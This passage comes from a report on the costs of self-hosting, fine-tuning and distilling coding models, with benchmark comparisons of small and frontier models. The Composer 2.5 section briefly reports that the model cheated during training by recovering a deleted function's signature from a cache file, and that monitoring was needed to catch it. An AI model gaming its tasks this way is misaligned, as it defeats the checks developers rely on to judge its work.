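The 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up 16 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and one 50,000-token context takes up another 13 GB. Together they just fit on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) prices the card at about $2,000. Two hundred cards would cost $400,000, about the same as one eight-GPU server.

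Each developer runs 200 tasks a month. If each task takes ten minutes, the card runs for 33 hours a month and is idle 95% of the time. Spread over three years, the card costs $56 a month, and electricity for those 33 hours adds about $3. Each task therefore costs about $0.29, excluding installation and repairs. That is a little over half the price of the same task on Claude Opus 5.5, but about 16 times the $0.0185 it costs on Claude Haiku 5.5.

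Rental prices are a more recent guide to what workstation hardware is worth. In November 2026, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* showed a typical price of $1.46 an hour for an RTX PRO 6000, a 96 GB workstation card, or $233 for 160 working hours. That is more than the $185 per developer that the example firm would pay for all its tasks at Opus 5 prices. A GB10, a small desktop chip with 119 GB of slower memory, rented for about $0.37 an hour, or $60 for the same hours.

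*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculates how long an RTX 5090 takes to pay for itself compared with using cheap paid models. At a million tokens a day, the answer is 8,772 days, or 24 years. The time falls in proportion as use rises, so a developer using 200 million tokens a month would need about three and a half years. These are best-case figures for short requests, and long documents in the prompt make the payback period five to thirty times longer.

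Running the model adds almost nothing to the hardware bill if the developer already owns a laptop with enough memory. Few office laptops have enough, and adding more has become expensive because AI data centres have bought so much memory that other buyers face a shortage. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, 2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects PC shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that ordinary processors are also in short supply because agents use so many of them to run their tools.

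The shortage especially affects local models because they need much more memory than ordinary office software. The $2,000 card price dates from 2025, so a firm should recalculate with a current quotation. If the card costs $3,000, the cost per task rises from $0.29 to $0.43. At $4,000 it reaches $0.57, and the card no longer saves money compared with Opus 5.5.

### Cheap disk and scarce accelerator memory

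A model's size on disk follows from the number of bits per parameter:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 18 GB | 9 GB | 4.5 GB |
| 32 billion parameters | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| GLM-5.2, 753 billion parameters | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |

Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger than 4 bits per parameter implies. The version of GLM-5.2 used in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) took up about 465 GB. Its number format adds an 8-bit scale for every 16 parameters, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per parameter, and the file keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. Compression still let the model fit on four B200s instead of needing more than eight.

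Disk space for all this costs very little. Bernstein estimates that a typical rack has two petabytes of storage costing around $20,000, or $10 per terabyte. It puts storage at only 1% to 1.5% of a data centre's cost. At that price per terabyte, the full 16-bit version of GLM-5.2 would take up about $15 worth of disk. A small firm would pay more, especially for fast disks, but even ten times as much would be only about $150.

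An H200 accelerator has 141 GB of memory and costs $30,000 to $55,000, or $210 to $390 per gigabyte, although this price also includes the processor. GLM-5.2 at 16 bits would fill eleven H200s, which would cost at least $330,000, and users' context would need additional memory.

The contrast matters most to a firm that wants many specialised versions of one model. Suppose it tunes the 32-billion model separately for 200 codebases. Full copies would take up 12.8 terabytes, about $128 worth of disk, but the firm would need 200 H100s to keep them all ready for use. It can avoid this by leaving the base model unchanged and training a small add-on, called an adapter, for each codebase. For a table of weights with m rows and n columns, a common kind of adapter stores:

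numbers in the adapter = r × (m + n)

Here r, the "rank", is a small number such as 16. If the example's model is 5,120 numbers wide and the adapter changes only the attention tables in its 64 layers, the adapter has about 34 million parameters and takes up 67 MB. Together, the 200 adapters take up 13 GB, about as much as the key-value cache for one task, and they can share a single copy of the base model.

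Logs also cost little to store. At about four bytes per token, the firm's 40 billion tokens a month take up 160 GB if it stores every call in full. Most of this is repeated context, so storing only the new text of each call would reduce it to about 8 GB. A firm that plans to train on its agents' work later doesn't need to delete logs to save disk space, though it may well want to delete them for privacy.

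### Energy

Published studies of the energy used by small and large models often compare a measurement with an estimate. In *Emissions and Performance Trade-off Between Small and Large Language Models*, Garg, Gaba and colleagues (2026) used tracking software to record the emissions of tuned models with up to 250 million parameters. The 150-million-parameter TinyCodeLM emitted about 0.1 grams of carbon dioxide per query and solved 12.8% of a set of short Python problems. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, solved 65.9%, with estimated emissions of 3.66 grams per query.

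The figure for DeepSeek is an estimate rather than a measurement. The calculation started from an estimate of 4.32 grams per query for GPT-3, a model from 2020, assumed 100 tokens per query, and scaled the result by the number of active parameters. Serving has become much more efficient since then, so the DeepSeek figure is probably too high. The small models' figures also vary strangely. TinyCodeLM's emissions were 17 times those of CodeT5-small, although it has only two and a half times as many parameters. The safest conclusion is that very small models use much less energy and fail at most of the coding.

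For large models, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives only an upper limit on the energy used in chat. One chatbot query uses less than a microwave oven does in ten seconds, which is under 3 watt-hours for a 1,000-watt oven. An agent task with 20 long calls would use more.

A rough calculation suggests that a small model on a developer's desk uses more electricity per task than a shared server. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, so a ten-minute task at full power uses 96 watt-hours. A 10-kilowatt server running 42 tasks at once uses about 40 watt-hours per task in the same time, because the tasks share each reading of the weights. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each task costs 1.4 cents on the desktop card and 0.6 cents on the server. For a firm of this size, electricity therefore hardly affects the choice.

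### The break-even volume

A firm's own machine has a fixed monthly cost, while a paid service charges for each task. The machine becomes cheaper above a certain number of tasks:

break-even tasks per month = fixed monthly cost ÷ (service price per task − own running cost per task)

The 200-developer firm needs eight H100s for its 42 simultaneous tasks. At $2 per chip-hour they cost $11,680 a month, and the engineer's time adds $10,000, so the fixed cost is $21,680. The rent includes electricity, so the running cost per task is zero. The result depends heavily on which service the firm would otherwise use:

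| Paid service | Price per task | Break-even tasks per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.925 | 23,400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.55 | 39,400 |
| GLM-5.2, rented by the token | $0.347 | 62,500 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.0185 | 1,170,000 |

At the firm's volume of 40,000 tasks a month, its own server would save $15,300 a month compared with Opus 5 and almost nothing compared with Opus 5.5, and it would cost more than GLM-5.2. To break even with Haiku 5.5, the server would have to do 1.17 million tasks a month. It can do only about 184,000, even with 42 ten-minute tasks running at all times, and at that volume the rent alone is more than six cents a task.

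The same server looks excellent or terrible depending on how busy it is:

| Utilisation | Tasks per month | Own cost per task | Compared with Opus 5.5 | Compared with GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, day and night | 184,000 | $0.12 | Saves $79,500 | Saves $42,200 |
| Working hours only (22%) | 40,000 | $0.54 | Saves $300 | Loses $7,800 |
| 10% | 18,400 | $1.18 | Loses $11,600 | Loses $15,300 |

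A firm could easily fall to 10% if half its developers preferred another tool.

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured how load affects the cost per token on H100s that cost $6.98 an hour each. Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model on two chips, cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request a second and $0.87 at 25 requests a second. Another model cost 36 times as much per token when nearly idle as when fully loaded. In general, the real cost is the cost calculated for full use divided by the utilisation. The example firm makes about 1.4 calls a second during working hours, near the bottom of Patil's range, but its calls carry about a hundred times as much context as Patil's requests, so they load the machine more than that rate suggests.

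*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) applies a similar break-even formula to a single GPU. Against a service charging $0.60 per million tokens, the GPU would have to produce 3.7 billion tokens a month to break even, but it produced about 288 million at 70% utilisation. If the service charges $0.15 per million, the break-even rises to 14.9 billion. Even at full utilisation, the GPU would not break even, because its lowest cost per token is above the service's price.

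### Nights, peaks and staff

The firm could return its rented server every evening. For 160 hours a month the chips would cost $2,560 instead of $11,680, and the cost per task would fall to $0.31, slightly less than with GLM-5.2. But this requires a supplier that charges by the hour, has eight chips free every morning and doesn't charge extra. In a shortage, the firm may have no coding model that day. It could also keep the server and use it at night for work such as writing tests or reviewing old code. This saves money only if the firm would otherwise have paid for that work.

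Uneven demand can raise the cost of running your own servers. Developers don't start their agents at evenly spaced intervals, and if the busiest hour has twice the average of 42 tasks, the firm needs a second server or has to make people wait. With two servers running around the clock, the fixed cost is $33,360 and each task costs $0.83, 50% more than with Opus 5.5. That total assumes the staff cost stays at $10,000, which is optimistic. A paid service also limits how much a customer can use at once, but it doesn't charge for spare capacity overnight.

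Leaving out staff costs can reverse the result. Without the engineer's $10,000, the break-even against GLM-5.2 falls from 62,500 tasks to 33,700, so the firm's own server appears cheaper at 40,000 tasks.

This mistake matters less at very large volumes. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a paper about a conversational assistant, compares roughly $6 million a year for a proprietary service with $200,000 for self-hosting. The self-hosting figure excludes engineers, on-call staff and model development. The paper argues that labour wouldn't close the gap, which is reasonable because $5.8 million would pay for many engineers. A 200-developer firm spending $22,000 a month on models has no such margin.

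### Two published comparisons

Pan and colleagues compared nine open models with five paid ones and calculated how many months it would take to recover the price of the hardware:

| Open models | Price of the GPUs | Months to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 24 to 32 billion parameters | $2,000 | 0.3 to 3 |
| Medium, 70 to 120 billion | $15,000 to $30,000 | 2.3 to 34 |
| Large, 235 billion to 1 trillion | $60,000 to $240,000 | 4.3 to 69 |

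In the paper's table, EXAONE 4.0 32B running on one RTX 5090 generates 200 tokens a second, or 127 million tokens a month. The same number of tokens from GPT-5 would cost about $897. Electricity for the card costs about $14 a month, so the $2,000 card pays for itself in 2.3 months.

Almost every assumption favours the card. The hardware cost covers only the GPUs, not the computer that houses them, and staff costs are left out. Pan and colleagues assume that the hardware is fully busy throughout working hours, which Patil criticises. They state 160 such hours a month, but their capacity figures correspond to 176. They also treat two-thirds of the tokens as output, which costs more than input, although output makes up 1% of the tokens in the example firm's agent tasks. EXAONE's weights at 8 bits fill all 32 GB of the card, leaving no memory for a context.

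Updating only the token price, to that of Haiku 5.5, cuts the cost of the month's 127 million tokens from $897 to about $46, and the card then takes five years to pay for itself. Pan and colleagues do say that their model should be extended to staffing and maintenance, and that firms should revisit the choice as prices change.

Peng and colleagues compared a paid service with company-owned chips on real work in 2026. One developer at the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Pegatron used Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for 28 days, then GLM-5.1 and 5.2 on four of the company's own B200 chips for another 28. The Claude bill was $8,785. At $4 per chip-hour, the four B200s would have cost $10,752 if reserved for the entire 28 days, or $2,560 if the developer were charged for only 160 hours.

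The lower figure is fair only if other people use and pay for the machine during the remaining 76% of the time. Peng and colleagues call the 160 hours a billing convention, since the agents ran around the clock. When they added operating costs and labour, the shared machine was 40.1% cheaper than Claude and the reserved machine was 43.8% more expensive, so the result again depends on who pays for the idle hours.

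This study also shows that costs per token can mislead. Claude cost $0.57 per million tokens and the shared machine $2.83, yet Claude's total bill was more than three times as high because the developer's set-up processed 17 times as many tokens with it. The two periods are also hard to compare because the developer used a different harness and worked on different tasks in each. Repairs made up 75% of the commits (saved changes to the code) with GLM and 46% with Claude, but with only one developer, it is hard to say how much of that difference was due to the model.

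### Renting an open model by the token

A firm that rents an open-weight model by the token from a hosting company has no fixed cost and therefore no break-even volume, because keeping the machines busy is the host's job. Ornn calculates that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for roughly a fifth of the cost of a closed model with a comparable score on a general test of intelligence. This doesn't hold at every score, and the best closed models score higher than any open one in Ornn's sample. At Uber, according to Gergely, a code review costs at most $0.30 with an open model, compared with $0.50 with the cheapest frontier model and $2.50 with the most expensive. Uber cut its cost per AI session by 52%, but only part of that saving comes from hosted open models, because it also shortened contexts and lowered the models' effort settings.

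Competition between hosts limits how much a firm can save by running the same model itself. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on models that an organisation controls for itself, reports that self-hosting GLM-5.2 saved 19.7% compared with third-party hosts. The example firm, which spends $13,900 a month on GLM-5.2, would save $2,700, about a quarter of what the engineer costs. At the same percentage saving, its bill would have to reach about $51,000 a month before the saving covered the engineer's time. *Thomson* also gives reasons to self-host other than a lower monthly bill, such as control over uptime and protection against later price rises.

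Customers can switch hosts more easily than they can switch providers of closed models. Ornn found 18 to 22 hosts for several popular open models, with the most expensive charging 1.8 to 5.6 times as much for output as the cheapest. Some of that difference reflects the quality of service, since a cheap host may compress the model more heavily or be less reliable. Hosting also sends a customer's code off its premises, which some firms cannot allow. Tuning a model for one customer loses part of the benefit of pooling, although a host that supports adapters can still share the base model among customers.

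A cheap hosted model is a fairer comparison for a small model on the firm's own server than a frontier model is. Part of any saving over a frontier model comes from using a weaker one, and the firm could get that part without buying hardware, by renting a cheaper model. At Haiku 5.5 prices, its 40,000 tasks would cost $740 a month, compared with $21,680 on its own server. Paying 29 times as much makes sense only if the server's model does considerably better work than Haiku or the code has to stay on the premises.

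## What it costs to specialise a model in code, and what that buys

A firm that wants better work from a small model can train it further on programming or on its own codebase. The computing can cost a few dollars or many millions, but for most firms staff time costs more.

### From an adapter to a new model

Training runs text through the model, compares its predictions with the real text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. It takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading the same text:

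operations for training ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the cheapest method, trains only a small adapter. A firm might train a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each, going through them three times. At $2 an hour, an H100 running at 40% of its peak of about a thousand trillion operations a second could train all the parameters in under two hours, for $3.50. LoRA would cost a little over $2 because it skips about a third of the arithmetic.

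LoRA reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning far more than it reduces the computation. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, and typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, gradients and optimizer's running averages. A 32-billion-parameter model therefore needs 512 GB, most of the memory in an eight-H100 server. LoRA leaves the model's 64 GB of weights unchanged and trains a small adapter that needs about half a gigabyte, so one H100 is enough for short examples. A variant called QLoRA compresses the unchanged weights to 4 bits each.

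Distillation costs more because a stronger model, the teacher, has to produce the examples. In *SERA*, an Allen Institute for AI project, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) paid 9 to 19 cents per example. Of that, 5.6 cents went to training the smaller model, the student, and the rest to running the teacher.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, without a teacher. The model tries each task several times, a program scores the attempts, often by running tests, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This costs more than distillation because the model generates all the attempts during training, each in its own isolated copy of the codebase. A weak model also succeeds too rarely to learn much. Shen and colleagues estimate that the computing for two 32-billion-parameter agents trained this way cost $9,202 for SkyRL-Agent and $18,360 for DeepSWE, and that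 distillation reaches SkyRL-Agent's score for $352.

Training from scratch costs by far the most. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, a modest amount by recent standards, needs 1.3 million H100-hours by the formula above.

| Method | Example | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 7 billion parameters, 10,000 short examples | $2 |
| Full fine-tuning | The same | $3.50 |
| Distillation | SERA, 32 billion parameters, one codebase | $1,300 |
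| Reinforcement learning | SkyRL-Agent and DeepSWE, 32 billion parameters | $9,200 to $18,400 |
| Training from scratch | 32 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | $2.7 million |

The results of specialising a model vary as much as the costs. A few dollars of training can make a model follow one output format reliably, but can't make it able to navigate a large codebase.

### Turning an agent's logs into training data

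*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* outlines six steps for moving an agent's work from a large model to small ones:

1. Record every model call the agent makes, apart from direct conversation with people. Encrypt the logs, restrict access to them and remove information about where they came from.
2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and remove personal and confidential data.
3. Use software to group similar calls and find the tasks that recur.
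4. Choose one or more candidate small models for each task, based on their abilities, licence and memory needs.
5. Fine-tune each candidate on the examples for its task, with LoRA, full fine-tuning or distillation.
6. Retrain the small models periodically on new data, along with the router that decides which model gets each call.

Agents at the firm of 200 developers make 40,000 calls a day, so the firm could log 100,000 as training examples in two and a half working days. Each call is 50,000 tokens long, but full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 of them would cost only about $90, plus the cost of the extra attention computation that long contexts need.

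The quality of the examples is a harder problem. Many logged calls come from failed tasks, and others are near-duplicates. Belcak and colleagues suggest filtering calls by whether the whole task succeeded, which requires someone to record the outcome. They offer the six steps as an untested outline, which suits narrow, repetitive calls better than open-ended programming.

### How SERA makes its examples

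SERA trains a model to carry out whole programming tasks. Earlier distillation methods for such tasks typically planted a bug in a codebase, had the teacher model fix it and ran the project's tests to check the fix, which works only where the tests are good. Shen and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need the tests.

The teacher, usually the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, receives a randomly chosen function and a vague instruction that it has a certain kind of problem, drawn from a list of 51. The problem may not exist. The teacher looks around and changes something anyway, and often it tidies the code instead of fixing a bug. It then describes the change as a developer would when asking colleagues to accept it. In a fresh attempt, the teacher sees only this description and tries to make the same change again. A simple program compares the two versions:

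recall = lines of the first change that reappear in the second ÷ all lines of the first change

The student learns from the teacher's complete record of an attempt, called a trajectory, which includes its searches, edits and reasoning. When Shen and colleagues removed the reasoning from 4,200 trajectories, the student's score fell from 41% to 23%.

The line check mattered much less. With up to 7,400 trajectories, students trained on attempts with a recall of zero did about as well as those trained on perfect matches. Shen and colleagues suggest that the student is mainly learning how to explore a codebase and turn a request into an edit, which it can learn even from a wrong attempt. They expect correct examples to matter more once a model has mastered those skills.

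They tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 public Python projects, in which an agent has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The student, Qwen 3 32B, solved 24.4% before this training. The costs below include both running the teacher and training the student:

| Trajectories | Cost | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | $75 | 33.5% |
| 3,000 | $560 | 39.7% |
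| 7,400 | $1,382 | 44.0% |
| 16,000 | $2,987 | 46.6% |

The first $75 added nine percentage points, and the next $2,900 added another 13. With GLM-4.6 (357 billion parameters) as the teacher, the best student solved 49.5% at a context of 32,000 tokens and 54.2% at 64,000.

The $2,000 that Shen and colleagues advertise for a general coding agent is the cost of matching DeepSWE, which solved 42.2% of tasks. They trained the model that solved 49.5% on 25,224 trajectories at about 17 cents each, so it cost at least $4,300. These trajectories were all second attempts. If the first attempts they depended on cost as much to generate, the total is closer to $7,200.

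### One codebase at a time

A firm is likely to care more about its own code than about public Python projects in general. To imitate that case, Shen and colleagues trained a separate student on 8,000 trajectories from each of three projects, at a cost of about $1,300 each. They compared the students with the teacher and with Devstral Small 2:

| Project and context | Specialised student | Teacher | Devstral Small 2 |
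|---|---|---|---|
| Django, 32K | 52.2% | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| Sympy, 32K | 51.1% | 48.9% | 47.6% |
| Sphinx, 32K | 37.1% | 43.5% | 39.0% |
| Django, 64K | 56.6% | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Sympy, 64K | 48.0% | 56.0% | 56.2% |
| Sphinx, 64K | 35.6% | 48.9% | 53.8% |

Specialisation clearly helps. A student trained on 10,000 general trajectories solved only 45.6% of the Django problems at 32K. The evidence that a student can match its teacher is much weaker, and Shen and colleagues rate that result as low-confidence. Each student's 32K score also comes from the example-filtering method that worked best for its project. Without filtering, all three students scored below the teacher. At 64K, the students scored below both competitors on every project, probably because their training had stopped at 32K.

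Shen and colleagues' results don't support their claim that a specialised model gives any team an advantage on its own code that "frontier labs cannot close regardless of their scale". The teacher was about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and the specialisation test included no frontier model. Django, Sympy and Sphinx are public, so the base model had probably seen their code already, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. Specialisation could help more on a private codebase, because a general model knows nothing about it, or less, because the student starts with no knowledge of the code to build on. Shen and colleagues had no test on private code, so their results don't show which.

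The general scores were also well below those of frontier models at the time. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 73.3% for Anthropic's cheap Haiku 4.5, both released in 2025. These models had different harnesses and possibly longer contexts, so the gap of about 20 points is approximate. OpenAI has since stopped reporting the test because frontier models could write the official fixes from memory. A firm choosing in December 2026 would be comparing a SERA model with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are several generations newer than GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5.

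### Composer: a specialist with a trillion parameters

Cursor specialised a very large model instead. It took Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, and continued training it on text that was mostly code. It then applied reinforcement learning in copies of the environment its customers use, with the same harness and tools. A penalty for long answers taught the model to finish easy tasks quickly and spend more effort on hard ones.

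Cursor published these scores for Composer 2 in March 2026, in percent:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2's gain over Kimi is largest on CursorBench, whose tasks come from the work of Cursor's engineers. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain nearly disappears if we use the 73.0% that Moonshot reported for Kimi with a different harness. Composer 2 therefore learned, in part, how to work with Cursor's tools. That is useful to Cursor's customers, and Cursor offers the model only to them.

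Composer 2.5 followed in May on the same base. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it used 25 times as many artificial tasks as before. In some, an agent removed a feature from a working codebase and the model had to rebuild it. The model sometimes cheated, in one case by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and Cursor needed monitoring software to catch this. Any firm that uses reinforcement learning has to pay for similar checks.

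According to Cursor's *Composer*, 85% of the computation behind Composer 2.5 went into this additional training, which leaves 15% for the original Kimi model. Cursor therefore used more than five times as much computation to specialise the model as Moonshot used to build it, and very few firms could afford to do the same.

An outside test supports the claim that Composer 2.5 is good value. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a score of 62 on its index of coding agents, compared with 48 for Composer 2, 66 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5. Composer 2.5 cost $0.07 a task, while Opus 4.7 cost $4.10 and GPT-5.5 cost $4.82 at their highest settings. All three now have newer rivals, and frontier prices have fallen.

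At current list prices, the example firm's standard task costs $0.235 on Composer 2.5, or $9,400 a month, compared with $22,000 a month on Opus 5.5. But Cursor also sells a faster version, which was the default at launch. At the rates in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the same task costs $0.745 on that version, or $29,800 a month, so a firm that kept the default could pay more than it would for Opus 5.5.

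SpaceX now owns Composer. Cursor (2026) announced the completed sale on 14 August, and *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026) gives the price as $60 billion. Cursor was renamed Grok Build at the end of November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). It still offers other companies' models. OpenAI had planned to withdraw its own on 12 November, but *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (AlternativeTo, 2026) reports that OpenAI has extended access without announcing an end date.

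Cursor, which built its specialised model on Kimi, is now also training a much larger model from scratch with its new owner's AI division, using ten times as much computation in total. The most successful seller of a specialised coding model is thus becoming a frontier laboratory, presumably because it expects to gain more from a better base model than from specialising Kimi further.

### How long a specialist stays ahead

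Shen and colleagues accept that in distillation the teacher's ability largely limits the student's, and that beyond a certain point a better teacher helps more than additional examples. Reinforcement learning can go further, as the gap between Composer 2 and Kimi shows. But many firms would be content to match the teacher on cheaper hardware. SERA's student runs on one 80 GB chip, while GLM-4.5-Air needs eight H100s for its full context, or two if the firm compresses the model and accepts a shorter context.

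The firm could instead rent the teacher model. At the prices Shen and colleagues list for GLM-4.5-Air, the example firm would pay less than 5 cents for its task, compared with 54 cents on its own server. A student model that only equals such a teacher saves no money, though it keeps the code on the premises.

New general models may also overtake a specialist within months. The developers of the web framework Ruby on Rails (2026) test models on 21 tasks in one codebase, with three attempts at each. In August, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 67% of attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 92%. In September, they added GLM 5.3 Flash, a cheap general model, which succeeded in 83% at five cents an attempt. A firm renting GLM-5.2 could have had that improvement by switching models, without preparing any training examples.

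The firm can respond by training again on a newer base, which SERA makes fairly cheap, but old examples may not carry over well. Training on trajectories from an earlier project, SWE-smith, brought Qwen 2.5 32B to 32.6% on SWE-bench Verified but the newer Qwen 3 32B only to about 25%. The number of examples differed somewhat between the two runs, but Shen and colleagues suspect that the method had become tuned to the older model. A firm should therefore test the new base without specialisation first, in case it is already good enough.

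The codebase changes as well. A specialised model can still read the current files in its context, and a project's conventions change more slowly than its functions, so the training should stay useful for a while. SERA doesn't show how quickly the benefit fades, because its training examples came from five versions of each project, spread across the same period as the test problems. A firm's model always works on code written after its training. SERA's later versions probably also contained the fixes for earlier test problems, although the training examples didn't use the problems themselves.

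Changing the harness can reduce performance more than changing the code. SERA was trained on one set of tools, and it performed much worse when their format differed even slightly. In Claude Code, it tried to call a "submit" tool that doesn't exist there.

Contracts may rule out some teacher models. Closed laboratories commonly forbid customers from using a model's outputs to build competing models, and a firm needs legal advice on whether its in-house coding model would count. This affects the six-step procedure because the logs of an agent that runs on Claude or GPT consist largely of such outputs. Closed laboratories also often hide their models' full reasoning, the kind of text that made SERA's examples effective. An open-weight teacher with a permissive licence avoids both problems but may be weaker. Open base models can also carry conditions. Moonshot described Cursor's use of Kimi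 as part of an authorised commercial partnership, in a statement that Willison (2026) reposted.

### The price with upkeep

For the example firm, suppose that an engineer's time costs $100 an hour and that the firm trains one SERA-style model for one codebase, then retrains it three times during the year:

| First-year cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Four rounds of examples and training at $1,300 | $5,200 |
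| Setting up the data preparation, 80 hours | $8,000 |
| Writing 200 private test tasks, one hour each | $20,000 |
| Checking and installing four versions, 24 hours each | $9,600 |
| Running the tests, four times per version | $400 |
| Total | $43,200 |

The hours are guesses, but computing would remain a small part of the total even if they were halved. The private tests are the largest item, and the firm needs them to know whether the new version is better than the old one or than a rented model. It also has to run them more than once. In SERA's experiments, scores typically varied by 1.2 percentage points between otherwise identical training runs, and Shen and colleagues estimate that it takes about four runs to detect a two-point improvement reliably.

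The upkeep adds 9 cents to each task when spread over 40,000 tasks a month. The firm's own server costs 54 cents a task, so the total rises to 63 cents, compared with 55 cents for Opus 5.5.

Specialising is less economical across several codebases. Five separate models that share only the set-up work cost $184,000 a year in upkeep, or 38 cents a task. One model for all of them would be cheaper, but it loses much of the benefit. When Shen and colleagues trained a student on Django and Sympy together, with 4,000 trajectories from each, it averaged 48.2% on the two projects, compared with 47.3% for the student with general training.

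## Which coding work a small model can do well enough

Small models now write short, clearly specified pieces of code almost as well as frontier models do, but they fall much further behind on long changes across many files. Benchmarks differ in which of these they measure, so a high score on one may be weak evidence of how well a model does another kind of work.

### Single functions and line completion

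Most research on small coding models uses short functions. In HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, the model receives the first line of a function and a description, and writes the rest. A program then runs tests on the result. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves at the first attempt. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

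pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The published score is the average over all the problems.

A study from July 2025 shows what small models could do at that time. Hasan, Waseem and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation*, tested 20 open models with 0.4 to 10 billion parameters, all released between 2022 and 2024. These are some of their averages over HumanEval and two other sets of short Python problems:

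| Model | Solved at first attempt | Solved within ten | Memory used |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter 6.7B | 67% | 74% | 23.3 GB |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 65% | 77% | 23.7 GB |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59% | 72% | 10.8 GB |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 54% | 68% | 6.6 GB |
| CodeLlama 7B | 37% | 55% | 23.6 GB |
| PolyCoder 2.7B | 3% | 7% | 14.2 GB |

Training mattered at least as much as size, since Qwen's 1.5-billion-parameter model easily beat CodeLlama 7B. Within the Qwen family, going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters added 11 points and took 3.6 times the memory. A single developer would need less memory than the table shows, because the tests usually generated ten answers at once. Hasan and colleagues found no significant difference in speed between size groups, but they ran half the models on a graphics card with about three times the memory bandwidth of the card used for the other half.

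On a separate benchmark that includes repairing code, the median first-attempt score was 25% in Java, 23% in Python and JavaScript, and 16% in C++. Hasan and colleagues found that these differences were not statistically significant. However, their test treated each language as if it had its own set of models, so the wide spread between good and bad models could easily hide a real difference of several points. Comparing each model's own scores across languages would have been more likely to detect such a difference.

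*Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (Zhang and Kothari, 2025) tested six larger models on 944 problems from the practice site LeetCode in five languages. No model produced a compile error in Python or JavaScript, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder was prone to them in Go, partly because Go's compiler rejects mistakes that in Python appear only when the program runs. Overall, this specialised model did worse than GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but better than Llama 3.3, a general model more than twice its size.

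By late 2026, the best small models scored at or near the maximum on short coding tests such as SvelteBench, which sets tasks in Svelte, a framework for building web pages. In October, Google's open Gemma 4 31B scored 100%, the same as GPT-6 Astra. A compressed Qwen 3.6 27B running on a local machine scored 93.3%, the same as Claude Opus 5.5. The older Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5.5 with 100%, so the test can no longer rank strong models. For work of this kind, a firm can reasonably choose a model on speed and price.

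The local Qwen model in SvelteBench took about nine and a half minutes per answer because it wrote more than 5,000 tokens at 9 tokens a second. That is far too slow for line completion, which needs a model with few active parameters and no lengthy reasoning.

Qwen3-Coder-30B, which uses about 3.3 billion parameters per token, fits that description better. In InsiderLLM's *Qwen3-Coder on RTX 3090 and 3060*, it scored 61% on HumanEval, compared with 84% for the general-purpose Qwen 3.6 27B. But two-thirds of its failures were correct code followed by an explanation, which the test software tried to run. Counting those answers as correct would raise its score to about 87%. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the two models tied, and Qwen3-Coder wrote about five times as fast. It is a good choice for completion if the editor cuts off the explanation.

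### Why short tests don't predict agent work

Gemma 4 31B did at least as well as Qwen 3.6 27B on the Svelte tasks. But on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes real problems in existing Python projects, Gemma solved 52.0% and Qwen 3.6 27B 77.2%, according to Alibaba's Qwen team.

In a function test, the model gets a complete description and replies once. An agent has to find the relevant files, work out what the request implies, call its tools in the right format and respond to error messages. Mistakes also accumulate. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95^20, or 36%. At 99% per step, it is 82%. Agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the real effect is milder, but a difference between models that is barely visible on single functions can still determine whether a long task succeeds.

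### Bug fixes and small edits

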